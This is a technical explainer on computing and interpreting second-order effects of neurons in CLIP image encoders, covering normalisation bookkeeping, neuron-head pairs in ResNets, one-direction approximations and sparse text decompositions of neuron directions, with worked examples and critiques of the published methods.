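Write $\Gamma^{l'}$ for the fixed linear map that subtracts a vector's mean and multiplies by the gains of layer $l'$, and $\Gamma$ for the same map in the final normalisation. Let $\sigma_i^{l'}(I)$ be the recorded scale of token $i$ on entering attention layer $l'$, and $\sigma(I)$ that of the class token at the end. Apart from constant terms, the number and the vector for each head become

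$$s_n^{l',h}(I)=\frac{1}{\sigma(I)}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\frac{p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)}{\sigma_i^{l'}(I)},\qquad v_n^{l',h}=P\,\Gamma\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,\Gamma^{l'}\,w^{l,n}$$

The scales are single numbers, so they become part of $s$, and $v$ stays the same for every image. Each head therefore passes on the neuron's output in a fixed direction, even with normalisation.

The scales can still change the overall result. In the worked example, suppose both heads belong to the same layer and the scales of the three tokens are 1, 2 and 0.5. Dividing the activations by these scales gives 0, 1 and 1. The weighted activations become 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and the effect becomes (0.85, 0.66). The neuron now adds only about 1.3 times as much "snow" as "sled", down from more than twice as much. A final scale of 2 would halve the effect to (0.425, 0.33) without changing its direction.

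*From Weights to Concepts* folds the gains, offsets and mean subtraction into the attention weights and leaves out the scale. This works because the paper is looking for the directions in which a head reads and writes, and dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. A second-order effect adds up vectors from many tokens with different scales, so the calculation has to include each token's scale.

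### Sharing out the constants

Gandelsman and colleagues arrange the terms differently. They write layer normalisation as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=A*x-B,\qquad A=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma},\qquad B=\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sigma}-\beta$$

The product $A*x$ splits into one part per source once $\sigma$ is frozen. The remainder $B$ doesn't come from any one source, so Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally. In their 2023 work on attention heads, they split the final normalisation's $B$ among all combinations of token, layer and head, which in ViT-B-32 would be 50 × 12 × 12 = 7,200 shares. For second-order effects, they split $B$ among the neurons that can contribute.

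Equal shares are a bookkeeping choice. For the mean, we can instead subtract each source's own mean from it, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing computations in a diffusion model that processes image and text tokens together, notes that mean subtraction is linear and freezes only the scale. The formula with $\Gamma$ does the same, which leaves only the offsets $\beta$ to divide among the sources.

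Both methods give the same total. At any one normalisation, the shares they assign to a source differ only by a multiple of the gain vector $\gamma$, plus any difference in how they divide the offsets. With equal shares, a neuron whose activation is zero at every token still receives a small part of $\mu\gamma/\sigma$, which varies from image to image. If we instead subtract each source's own mean, that neuron receives only a share of the offsets. The second method seems cleaner for describing single neurons, although the equal shares are tiny with tens of thousands of neurons.

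Gandelsman and colleagues note that most of the added terms are constant biases, which drop out when an experiment subtracts the average over a dataset. Mistakes in the constants therefore affect mean ablation less than mistakes in the scales, which multiply the part of the effect that varies.

The full formula in the paper's appendix appears to contain notation errors. It adds $B$ where the definition subtracts it, and it labels one normalisation with the neuron's layer where the label should probably be the receiving head's layer. It also puts the constants inside the brackets that the activation and attention weight multiply. If the formula were applied literally, a neuron's share of the constants would grow with its activation, and the shares would no longer add up to $B$. Anyone writing new code should derive these terms from the definition of layer normalisation instead of copying the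 printed formula.

### Splitting a head's output by source

Second-order effects divide an attention head's direct effect by where it came from. The token that enters attention layer $l'$ is the running total of everything earlier layers wrote there:

$$z_i^{\,l'-1}=z_i^{0}+\sum_{k<l'}\big[\mathrm{Attn}^{k}\big]_i+\sum_{k<l'}\sum_{n}p_i^{k,n}(I)\,w^{k,n}+\sum_{k<l'}b^{k}$$

The term $z_i^0$ is the input embedding, $[\mathrm{Attn}^k]_i$ is what the heads of layer $k$ wrote at token $i$, and $b^k$ is the bias vector that MLP block $k$ adds at every token. With attention weights and scales frozen, a head applies the same linear map to each term. Its direct effect is therefore a sum of four parts:

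- The part from neurons is the sum of their second-order effects through this head.
- The part from the input embedding comes from the patch's colours and position, or from the class token's starting value, without any processing by the layers between.
- The part from earlier heads contains whatever they wrote at the tokens this head attends to. Some of that may itself have come from neurons further back, but the calculation credits it to the earlier head.
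- The part from biases covers the learned constants of the MLP blocks, the attention blocks and the normalisations.

A head in the last layer of ViT-B-32 receives input from 33,792 neurons and 132 heads in earlier layers, as well as the input embedding and the biases. The heads' direct effects already include the neurons' second-order effects, so adding the two would count the second-order effects twice.

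The split also provides a test of the code. For one image and one head, the sum of the four parts should equal what the head added to the class token in the ordinary run, except for rounding error. *DifFRACT* adds back any leftover difference in its frozen attention blocks so that on the original input they match the original output to floating-point precision. A test should measure this difference before adding anything back, because a large one means that a term is missing or wrong.

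A quicker test covers a whole layer at once. The second-order effects of its 3,072 neurons should add up to what the MLP block's total output, minus its bias, contributes to the image embedding through the later attention heads. One can compute this contribution without separating the neurons.

### The same calculation in a ResNet

In the ResNet versions of CLIP the calculation is shorter and accounts for more of the embedding. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, treat each channel of the last convolutional block as a neuron. The block outputs a grid of positions, and the list of channel activations at each position serves as a token. The model makes a class token by averaging these tokens, adds a learned position vector to every token, and passes them all through a single attention layer. What this layer outputs for the class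 token is already the image embedding:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n,\,h,\,i} z_{i,n}\,a_i^{h}(I)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

The sum runs over all neurons $n$, heads $h$ and tokens $i$. Here $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is row $n$ of head $h$'s matrix, which is the neuron's fixed vector. The matrix maps directly from the neurons to the joint embedding space, so no separate output weights or projection are needed.

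No later layers follow, so there are no earlier heads that also contribute to the embedding. Bu and Gandelsman include the position vectors in the neurons' contributions, which then add up to the whole embedding. In a vision transformer, the second-order effects are only one of several parts. For a ResNet, however, the method reaches only the last block. A ResNet applies a nonlinear function, ReLU, after each residual addition, so the outputs of earlier blocks are no longer separate terms of a sum.

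Bu and Gandelsman collect every neuron's contributions through every head in a single run per image. They take their averages over 1,000 ImageNet test images.

### Images, hardware and code

For the vision transformers, Gandelsman and colleagues computed the averages on about 5,000 ImageNet training images and measured accuracy on the validation set. They ran all experiments on one A100 GPU, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of images. The slowest experiment, the layer-by-layer mean ablation of ViT-L-14, took five days even though they used only a tenth of the evaluation images for this model.

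ViT-L-14 is much slower than ViT-B-32 because computing all the weighted activations for one image takes about 38 times as many multiplications. The larger model has about 18 million combinations of a neuron and a later head, compared with 2.4 million in the smaller one, and each weighted activation is a sum over 257 tokens instead of 50.

A single late layer of the smaller model takes little compute. For layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the weighted activations of all 3,072 neurons take 24 × 50 × 3,072 multiplications, or about 3.7 million per image, compared with about 236 million for one of the model's MLP blocks. Storage can be the tighter limit. Saving every neuron's effect as 512 numbers for 5,000 images takes about 31 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving only the 24 weighted activations per neuron takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and the full effects can be recomputed from them when needed using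 the fixed vectors, which are stored only once.

Gandelsman and colleagues released their code under the MIT licence, which permits reuse and modification. According to its instructions, the code first computes and saves CLIP's embeddings and the labels for a subsample of ImageNet, along with the text vectors used as the classifier. It then computes the second-order effects for one chosen layer. Later stages use the saved effects to find each neuron's main direction, repeat the ablations and break the directions down into words. A notebook displays the images on which a neuron's effect is largest.

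The example commands use ViT-B-32 and layer 9. According to the instructions, the paper used different settings, including layers 8 to 10 together, to generate images that fool CLIP and to outline objects in pictures, so running the examples unchanged will not reproduce those published results.

### Mistakes that spoil a run

Several likely mistakes produce vectors of the right size and no error message, so it helps to know their symptoms.

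| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Starting the sum at the neuron's own layer | Neurons in the last layer get effects that aren't zero |
| Counting layers from 1 instead of 0 | A "layer 9" neuron in ViT-B-32 has 36 fixed vectors instead of 24 |
| Transposing the value-output matrix | The parts don't add up to the head's output |
| Normalising the neuron's vector on its own | The effect hardly grows when the activation does |
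| Leaving out the token scales | The parts don't add up, and the error changes from image to image |
| Leaving out the learned offsets | The total is wrong, but mean ablation hardly changes |
| Taking averages from unlike images | On the test images, effect minus average doesn't average out near zero |

Layer numbers are easy to misread because some papers and code libraries count from 0 and others from 1. In a 12-layer model, Gandelsman and colleagues place the largest direct effects in attention layers 9 to 11, which are the last three layers if the count starts at 0. The neurons with the largest second-order effects are one layer earlier, in layers 8 to 10. If the strongest neurons in another run appear one layer before or after this range, the only difference may be the numbering.

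Implementers risk transposing the value-output matrix by mistake because the multiplication appears in opposite orders in the two papers. Gandelsman and colleagues put the matrix to the left of the token, while Bu and Gandelsman put it to the right. The matrix is square in a vision transformer, so the program runs even if the matrix is wrongly transposed.

Applying the software's existing layer normalisation function to a neuron's vector on its own hides how strongly the neuron activated, because the function divides by the standard deviation of its input. Activations of 0.1 and 10 then give almost the same result, so the neuron seems equally important on every image where it is at all active.

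A mismatch between the data used for the averages and the data used for the test is harder to notice. Suppose a neuron's average effect is (0.3, 0.1) on photographs and (0.9, 0.2) on drawings. Replacing its effect on photographs with the average from drawings shifts the photographs' embeddings by (0.6, 0.1) on average. Such shifts can add up over the 3,072 neurons of a layer and lower accuracy even if the neurons carried no useful information about the photographs. Cropping the images differently, or using averages saved from another version of CLIP, can cause the same problem. Gandelsman and colleagues compute the averages on training images and test on validation images, so the two sets contain the same kind of picture but share no images.

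## Checking how simple a neuron's effect is, and splitting it by attention head

A short description in words can only fit a neuron whose effect is fairly simple, and the formula for the second-order effect doesn't guarantee that simplicity. For a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the effect depends on 24 weighted activations, one for each later head, and all of them can vary between images. Before describing any neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues checked which layers have large effects, how many images a neuron matters for, and whether its effect stays along one direction.

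For each check, they changed only the part of the image embedding that comes from the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer, then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

### The layers just before the late attention heads

Replacing every effect in a layer with its average reduced ViT-B-32's accuracy most for layers 8, 9 and 10. Removing layer 9's effects reduced it to 29.6 per cent. The neurons in these layers come just before attention layers 9 to 11, which contribute most of what distinguishes one embedding from another.

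The late heads seem to pass on mostly what neurons wrote a layer or two earlier. The architecture doesn't require this, because a layer 0 neuron's output stays in the residual stream, where the late heads can read it directly. Its output can also pass through 132 later heads, compared with 12 for a neuron in layer 10. Neurons in an early layer may still be important even if the drop for that layer is small, because they can also affect the embedding through later neurons, and the second-order effect leaves those routes out.

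Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the check on a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION data, using a tenth of the validation images. The largest drop was smaller than in ViT-B-32, and more layers contributed. One reason may be that the larger model has 24 layers instead of 12, so removing one layer takes away a smaller share of the neurons. But the models also differ in width, patch size and training data, and this comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The layers worth describing may be different in other versions of CLIP, so it's worth running this check before studying them.

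### How many images a neuron matters for

For the second check, the researchers ranked the images for each neuron by the length of the neuron's second-order effect. Replacing each neuron's effect with its average hardly changed accuracy when they did so only on images where the effect was short, but it lowered accuracy significantly when they did so only on the 100 images where the effect was longest. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

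Both tests are needed. Replacing the short effects with their average would also be harmless if the layer's neurons did nothing useful on any image, and replacing the long effects this way would lower accuracy even if the short ones together carried just as much information.

The 100 images per neuron can affect accuracy on thousands of images because every neuron has its own 100. If each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer has a long effect on 100 of 5,000 images, or 2 per cent, an average image gets long effects from about 61 neurons. Averaging the short effects then keeps the signal of these 61 neurons and removes that of the other 3,000 or so. Counting neurons per image is probably the more useful way to put the result for someone who wants to explain how CLIP embedded a particular picture, because they would read a few dozen descriptions per layer instead of thousands.

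Gandelsman and colleagues found between 29 and 59 strongly active neurons in layer 9 for each of a few example pictures. They counted a neuron as active if its effect was longer for that picture than for 98 per cent of ImageNet images. With that threshold, the average count over ImageNet has to be about 61, so these counts illustrate the result but aren't separate evidence for it.

The 2 per cent figure also depends on the dataset. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so 2 per cent equals the number of images in 20 classes. A neuron that responds to falling snow matters for few ImageNet images because few of them show snow. It would matter for a much larger share of photographs taken at a ski resort.

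Ranking images by the length of the effect can also miss some informative images. Suppose a neuron adds a long vector to nearly every image and almost nothing to pictures of deserts. The desert pictures tell us the most about the neuron, but they rank last because their effects are the shortest. Ranking by each effect's distance from the average effect would find them.

### One direction plus a constant

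The third check asks whether one vector can represent the neuron on all images. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate the effect of neuron $n$ as

$$\phi_n(I)\;\approx\;x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

Here $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect, and $r_n$ is the neuron direction, computed as the first principal component of the neuron's effects on the images where they have the largest norm. Only the number $x_n(I)$ depends on the image, so the approximation places all of a neuron's effects on one straight line in the joint embedding space.

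They replaced every effect in a layer with this approximation, one layer at a time, and accuracy barely fell. The same was true for ViT-L-14. All three patterns also appeared when they tested layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B-32 on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

The paper defines $x_n(I)$ as the norm of the projection of $\phi_n(I)$ onto $r_n$. Code should not follow this literally. A norm is never negative, so it loses the difference between an effect above the average and one below it. Projecting the whole effect and then adding $b_n$ also counts part of the average twice. If $r_n$ has length 1, the coefficient that gives the best fit is

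$$x_n(I)=\langle \phi_n(I)-b_n,\;r_n\rangle$$

### A second image for the worked example

The invented neuron from the worked example shows what this approximation can lose. Its fixed vectors were (1, 0.2) for head A and (0.1, 1) for head B. On the first image, it was most active at patch 1, and its effect was (1.49, 0.69), which is more "snow" than "sled".

Now take a second image with the same attention weights, on which the activations are 0 at the class token and 0.5 and 2 at the patches. Head A puts weights of 0.7 and 0.1 on the two patches, so its weighted activation is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55. Head B puts weights of 0.1 and 0.4 on them, which gives 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The effect is

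$$0.55\,(1,\,0.2)+0.85\,(0.1,\,1)=(0.635,\,0.96)$$

The neuron now adds more "sled" than "snow", and its two effects point about 32 degrees apart. The output weights, heads and attention are the same. The only change is that the neuron is now most active at a patch that head B attends to, instead of one that head A attends to. The direction of a neuron's effect therefore depends on the mix of heads that carry its output.

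A straight line passes through any two points, so testing the approximation requires at least one more image. If the neuron is inactive everywhere on the third image, the average of the three effects is (0.71, 0.55) and the first principal component is (0.88, 0.47).

| Image | Weighted activations (A, B) | Effect ("snow", "sled") | One direction plus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.45, 0.4 | (1.49, 0.69) | (1.37, 0.91) |
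| Second | 0.55, 0.85 | (0.635, 0.96) | (0.82, 0.61) |
| Third | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.07, 0.13) |

The single direction explains 85 per cent of the variation here, but it wrongly gives the second image more "snow" than "sled". In this case it captures how strongly the neuron acts, and much of what it misses is the difference between the two images.

### What 48.2 per cent means

Real neurons fit a single direction less well than this invented neuron does. At layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the first principal component explains 48.2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's second-order effects. Keeping only that component discards more than half of the variation, but accuracy barely falls.

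Both results can be true because an error changes CLIP's answer only if it is large enough to move another caption ahead of the winning one. The test also replaces the neurons of just one layer, so most of the embedding stays exact. Errors from different neurons also partly cancel. If 61 neurons make unrelated errors of similar size, the total error is about $\sqrt{61}$, or 8, times as large as one neuron's error, while their correct parts, if they all favour the same caption, add up to 61 times one neuron's correct part.

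The claim that a neuron writes in one direction therefore holds for ImageNet accuracy but not for the whole vector. Searching for similar photographs with CLIP involves comparing whole embeddings, so the discarded half could matter more there. It could also matter for telling apart similar things that ImageNet puts into one class.

The comparison between this figure and the ablation effect's 11.0 per cent also depends on how many dimensions each effect can vary in. If the variation were spread evenly, the first component would explain 4.2 per cent of it for a second-order effect with 24 dimensions, and 0.2 per cent for an ablation effect with 512. The observed share is about 12 times the even share for the second-order effect and about 56 times for the ablation effect.

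A similar question arises for whole attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads with an algorithm that looks for texts along which a head's output varies most. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) examines whether such descriptions reflect only the first few principal components of a head's output. To test this, the study also looked for texts that match the first component alone. In some cases, that component captured nearly all the essential information about what the head specialises in. A single direction may also be enough to find the main theme of a neuron whose first component explains only half of the variation. But the result holds only for some heads, so each head or neuron needs its own check.

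### Splitting the neurons of a ResNet by head

In the worked example, the neuron's direction shifted because two heads carried its output in different directions. Measuring the neuron's contribution through each head separately removes this problem. Bu and Gandelsman do this for the ResNet versions of CLIP and call each combination of a neuron and a head a neuron-head pair.

The main model is RN50x16, which uses about 16 times the compute of a standard ResNet-50, according to Radford and colleagues. Its last convolutional block has 3,072 neurons and the attention layer that follows has 48 heads, so there are 147,456 neuron-head pairs.

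The method covers only the last block because a ReLU follows each addition. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If one block contributes 3 to a channel and another contributes −2, the total is 1 and the ReLU leaves it at 1. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1.

One could record which channels the ReLU set to zero on a given image, much as researchers freeze the scale in layer normalisation. The sum would then be exact for that image, but less useful. A scale multiplies every entry of a vector by the same number, which keeps its direction the same, whereas a ReLU sets some entries to zero and keeps others. An earlier neuron's output would therefore reach the embedding in a direction that changed with the image, leaving no fixed vector to describe.

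For the last block, the contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

The bracketed term is the neuron's attention-weighted activation for that head, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the neuron's row of the head's matrix. Summing over the 48 heads gives the neuron's total contribution.

Bu and Gandelsman repeated the one-direction check for neurons and for neuron-head pairs. For each neuron or pair, they computed principal components from the 50 images, out of 1,000, on which it contributed most. They then rebuilt each of its contributions from the average contribution and one or more of these components. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for RN50x16 and the larger RN50x64.

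| What replaces the contributions | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per pair | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0 | – |

### Why pairs lose nothing

Bu and Gandelsman present the result for pairs as a finding, but it follows from the formula. The bracket is a single number and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the same vector on every image. Write $s(I)$ for the bracket and $\bar s$ for its average. The pair's average contribution is $\bar s\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$, and each image differs from the average by

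$$\big(s(I)-\bar s\big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

All these differences lie along one line, so the first principal component must be $W_{VO}^{n,h}$, scaled to length 1 and possibly with its sign reversed, and it explains all of the variation. Rebuilding the contribution from this component and the average reproduces it exactly. A model with random weights would also pass this test, with its accuracy unchanged. The 70.7 per cent result therefore confirms that the code works, but does not show anything about what CLIP has learned.

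The method therefore takes less computation than the published procedure. A pair's direction is a row of a matrix already in the model, so finding it doesn't require running images or computing principal components. Reading the direction from the weights also settles its sign. Principal components have an arbitrary sign, so a pair that pushes the embedding toward "butterfly" could appear to push away from it. Attention weights are positive and a ReLU never gives a negative activation, so apart from the position vectors that the model adds to the tokens, a pair can only push in the direction of its row.

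The same reasoning applies to vision transformers, apart from the constants that layer normalisation adds. In the worked example, each pair keeps its direction exactly, even though the sum of the pairs turns by 32 degrees.

The results for neurons, by contrast, were not guaranteed, because a neuron in RN50x16 mixes 48 fixed vectors and its contributions could vary in up to 48 dimensions. Restricting each neuron to one direction lowers accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while allowing four directions lowers it by only 0.7. In RN50x64, one direction lowers accuracy by 2.9 points and three lower it by 0.6. The neurons' contributions clearly don't lie along a single direction, but a handful of directions covers most of what matters for classification. Some of the remaining loss may come from estimating the components on just 50 images.

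Bu and Gandelsman contrast their ResNet neurons with those of vision transformers, which a single direction seemed to represent well, but the ResNet test is harder. The ResNet neurons' contributions make up the whole embedding, so the test replaces all of it at once. In the vision transformer, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only one layer's second-order effects and left the rest exact. A ResNet neuron also mixes 48 fixed vectors, compared with 24 for a layer 9 neuron in the vision transformer. The accuracies therefore don't show that ResNet neurons are less simple. Comparing the share of variation that the first component explains in each model would be fairer, though the different numbers of heads would still matter.

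### A few pairs carry most of the embedding

Bu and Gandelsman tested how the contributions are distributed across the 147,456 pairs, which the formula does not determine. They ranked the pairs by the length of their contribution vectors on the images where they contributed most, then kept the same top pairs for every image and replaced the rest with their averages. Keeping 20 per cent of the pairs, about 29,500, lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5 points. RN50x64 showed the same trend.

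In the vision transformers, each neuron mattered for few images, and different images relied on different neurons. RN50x16 is sparse in a different way, because a fixed minority of pairs accounts for most of the effect over the whole dataset. Far fewer of these pairs could matter for any one image, but the test doesn't measure that.

In the same test, keeping the top 10 per cent of neurons gave accuracy nearly 38 points lower than keeping the top 10 per cent of neuron-head pairs. Both choices keep about the same number of terms, since 307 neurons with 48 heads each make about 14,700 pairs. But choosing a neuron means taking all 48 of its pairs, including the weak ones, whereas choosing pairs allows any combination. The best set of pairs can therefore never be worse than the best set of neurons of equal size. The formula doesn't explain why the gap is so large, though. Its size suggests that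 a typical neuron has much of its effect through a few heads, and that its effect through the others varies little.

The test replaces the contributions of the other 80 per cent of the pairs with their averages, not with zero. Together these averages form a constant vector, which may have a large norm. Anyone simplifying the model this way would have to add that vector back to every embedding.

### Butterflies on clothing

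Splitting a neuron by head can also separate parts of what it responds to. Neuron 624 in RN50x16 contributes most on pictures of butterflies. Bu and Gandelsman examined the pair of neuron 624 and head 21 because its direction was the closest of all pairs to the word "butterfly". This pair contributes most on pictures of butterfly clothing, which resemble the neuron's top pictures much more than head 21's top pictures.

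The pair's direction doesn't show this specialisation. It is far more similar to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and the words that best make up the direction include none for clothes. The formula can explain this, because the fixed direction describes only what the pair adds, which is "butterfly". When the pair adds it depends on the number in front, which is large if the neuron is active at places the head attends to. If head 21 tends to attend to butterflies on clothing more than to other butterflies, the pair's top images will mostly show butterflies on clothing, even though its direction represents butterflies in general. Describing a pair properly may therefore take both its direction and its top images.

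To look for more cases, the researchers randomly selected six neurons from thirty whose directions closely matched an English word. They had ChatGPT compare each neuron's top images with those of its pairs and suggest more specific concepts. Guided by these suggestions, they inspected about five of the 48 pairs for each neuron and found narrower concepts for all six neurons. This shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are, because both the neurons and the pairs came from a pool likely to contain good examples. The study also didn't measure how often ChatGPT would suggest a narrower concept by chance, for example by giving it random groups of the same neuron's top images.

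### One direction can still mix concepts

A pair can have a single direction and still have more than one meaning. Suppose a pair's fixed vector is (0.7, 0.7) in the space of the worked example. It always adds equal amounts of "snow" and "sled", however strong its contribution is. If the two captions were "butterfly" and "router", the pair would be polysemantic despite being exactly one-dimensional. Bu and Gandelsman report that pairs remain polysemantic, and they find unrelated pictures among the top images of two of the three pairs they show in detail.

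They also tried to measure this by taking the ten images with the largest contributions for each neuron and each pair, and computing how far the images' embeddings lie from their common centre. A tight cluster should mean that the neuron or pair responds to one kind of image. They found far more tight clusters among the pairs than among the neurons, and they count this as an advantage of splitting.

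However, the comparison uses raw counts, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so we would expect many more tight clusters among the pairs even if splitting did not reduce polysemanticity. Comparing the share of units with a tight cluster would be more informative. The small image set is another problem. The ten images come from a sample of 1,000, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains about one image per class. If a unit responded only to routers, about nine of its ten images would still show something else, and it would look polysemantic even though it was not.

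### When to use neurons and when to use pairs

Whether to use one direction per neuron or one per neuron-head pair depends partly on how many descriptions someone can read. Layer 9 of ViT-B-32 has 3,072 neurons but 73,728 neuron-head pairs. One direction per neuron is usually more practical for surveying a layer or finding the neurons related to a given word, and the accuracy results suggest that it captures most of what matters for ordinary classification.

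The 48.2 per cent for layer 9 may hide large differences between neurons, so when studying a single neuron, it makes sense to compute how much of its variation the first component explains. Splitting the neuron by head adds little if that component explains nearly all the variation. But if it explains only a third, a description of its direction will be wrong for many images, as it was for the sled picture in the worked example, and it is better to describe neuron-head pairs. Heads whose fixed vectors for the neuron point in almost the same direction can share one description, so the neuron may need only three or four descriptions instead of 24.

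Splitting a neuron's effect by head may be most informative when the heads have clear roles. In ViT-L-14, Gandelsman and colleagues found heads whose main descriptions concern colours, letters, textures or the number of objects. For a neuron that responds to buses, one could measure how much of its effect passes through the head for colours. But many heads have no clear role. Head 21 in RN50x16 seems to be one of them, since its top descriptions are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta".

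Pairs are also preferable when the breakdown of an embedding must have no approximation error, because each pair's contribution is exactly a coefficient times a fixed vector. Bu and Gandelsman use pairs to outline objects in pictures and to track changes in a dataset. The main drawback is memory use. Storing every pair's contribution in RN50x16 as a vector of 768 numbers would take about 450 megabytes per image, and they used only 1,000 images because of the number of pairs. Storing just the coefficients takes about 0.6 megabytes per image.

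Neurons are easier to intervene on than neuron-head pairs. A neuron can be switched off by changing its activation at each token, but switching off a pair requires changing what one head receives from the neuron without changing what the other heads receive from it.

Neither a neuron nor a neuron-head pair is guaranteed to match one concept. If a pair still mixes several, it can't be split further by head, but it can be split by image. *DUNE* (2026) does this for neurons in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, by clustering what drives each neuron's activation. The number of clusters varies by neuron, from one to eight in the paper's examples.

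## Turning a neuron's direction into words

The neuron direction $r_n$ lies in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings, so it can be compared with the vectors of individual words. The word whose vector is closest in direction can misrepresent the neuron, and using the few closest words is often little better.

Suppose the joint embedding space has two dimensions and a neuron's direction is (0.8, 0.6). The text pool (the list of candidate texts) contains three words, each with a vector of length 1.

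| Word | Vector | Dot product with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| ship | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 |
| yacht | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| car | (0, 1) | 0.6 |

The nearest word is "ship", which leaves out that the neuron also pushes strongly toward "car". Adding the second-nearest word, "yacht", doesn't capture "car" either. Words close to the direction also tend to be close to each other, so a list of nearest words often repeats one meaning.

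*From Weights to Concepts* gives another example. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest word gives half of the meaning. It is better to write the direction as a weighted sum of several texts:

$$r_n\;\approx\;\hat r_n=\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $t_j$ is a text from the pool and $\gamma_j$ is its weight. The decomposition is sparse because only $m$ of the weights are nonzero.

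### Orthogonal matching pursuit by hand

Trying every possible set of texts would take far too long, since a pool of 30,000 words contains about 34 quadrillion sets of four. Gandelsman and colleagues instead use orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993 that adds one text at a time:

1. Start with a residual equal to the whole direction.
2. Pick the text whose dot product with the residual is largest, ignoring its sign.
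3. Refit the weights of all the texts picked so far, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the direction.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

In the example, the algorithm first picks "ship" with a weight of 0.936. Subtracting 0.936 × (0.96, 0.28) from the direction leaves a residual of (−0.099, 0.338). The residual's dot products are −0.099 with "yacht", 0 with "ship" and 0.338 with "car", so the algorithm picks "car" next.

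Now it refits both weights. Only "ship" contributes to the first coordinate, so its weight must be 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83. That contributes 0.83 × 0.28 = 0.23 to the second coordinate, and "car" supplies the remaining 0.37. The result is 0.83 "ship" plus 0.37 "car", which matches the direction exactly.

The refit lowered the weight of "ship" from 0.94 to 0.83 because the two word vectors overlap. Refitting also makes the residual perpendicular to every text in the sum, so the algorithm never picks the same text twice.

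0.8 "yacht" plus 0.6 "car" also matches the direction exactly. The algorithm missed this description because it picked "ship" in the first round and never drops a text it has picked. If we delete "ship" from the pool, the algorithm returns the "yacht" description for the same neuron. The description therefore depends on the pool and the algorithm as well as on the neuron.

The weights also don't measure how strongly the neuron pushes toward each word. "Car" has a weight of 0.37 in one description and 0.6 in the other, but its dot product with the direction is 0.6 in both.

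Negative weights are even easier to misread. If the pool contains only "ship" and "yacht", the algorithm returns 2.14 "ship" minus 1.26 "yacht", which is again exact. A reader would conclude that the neuron pushes the embedding away from "yacht", but its dot product with "yacht" is positive, at 0.8. The negative weight only corrects for the large amount of "ship". The dot product shows directly whether a neuron pushes toward or away from a word.

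### Choosing the pool

Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions. They made the descriptions by asking ChatGPT to list, for each ImageNet class, 40 characteristics that almost all images of the class share.

Single words are easy to read but often ambiguous. A description such as "Picture with falling snowflakes" gives the text encoder more context and looks more like the captions CLIP learned from. But a description can combine several things, so if the algorithm picks "Picture of a camper towing bicycles", the reader can't tell whether the neuron's direction matches the camper, the bicycles or both.

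The descriptions also reflect ImageNet's choice of classes, which include more than 100 breeds of dog. The top descriptions for neuron 600 in layer 9 of ViT-B-32 include a sleeping bag and a camper, but also a jumping Border Terrier. The same neuron gets "tents", "svalbard" and "miles" from the pool of common words.

A larger pool of texts usually allows a closer match. *From Weights to Concepts* compares four pools, from 3,498 sentences to the 1.35 million concepts of ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. ConceptNet gave the closest match with every search method and number of texts tested. This is partly because a larger pool offers more chances of a close match, even if its extra words mean little to a reader. For one direction that seems to stand for orange, ConceptNet returned "orange blossoms" and "peach color" but also "cyanodiethylgold".

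Many pools exclude sexual and violent terms, so they have no words for describing a direction that represents such content. Others drop near-synonyms to avoid repetition, which can remove distinctions like cherry red versus scarlet red.

### How many texts it takes

To test the decompositions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with $x_n(I)\,\hat r_n+b_n$, which is the one-direction approximation with the text version $\hat r_n$ in place of the original direction. They used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 texts per neuron and measured accuracy on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set.

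Using the exact directions barely lowers accuracy, so any larger loss in this test comes from putting them into words. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Image descriptions gave better accuracy than single words when there were few texts, but the gap vanished with more texts. Some of the descriptions' advantage may come from using ImageNet classes both to write and to test them.

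The main weakness of this evidence is that the published lists show only the top four of the 128 texts, while the accuracy result applies to the full sum. Almost nobody will read that sum, which contains 393,216 weights for the whole layer.

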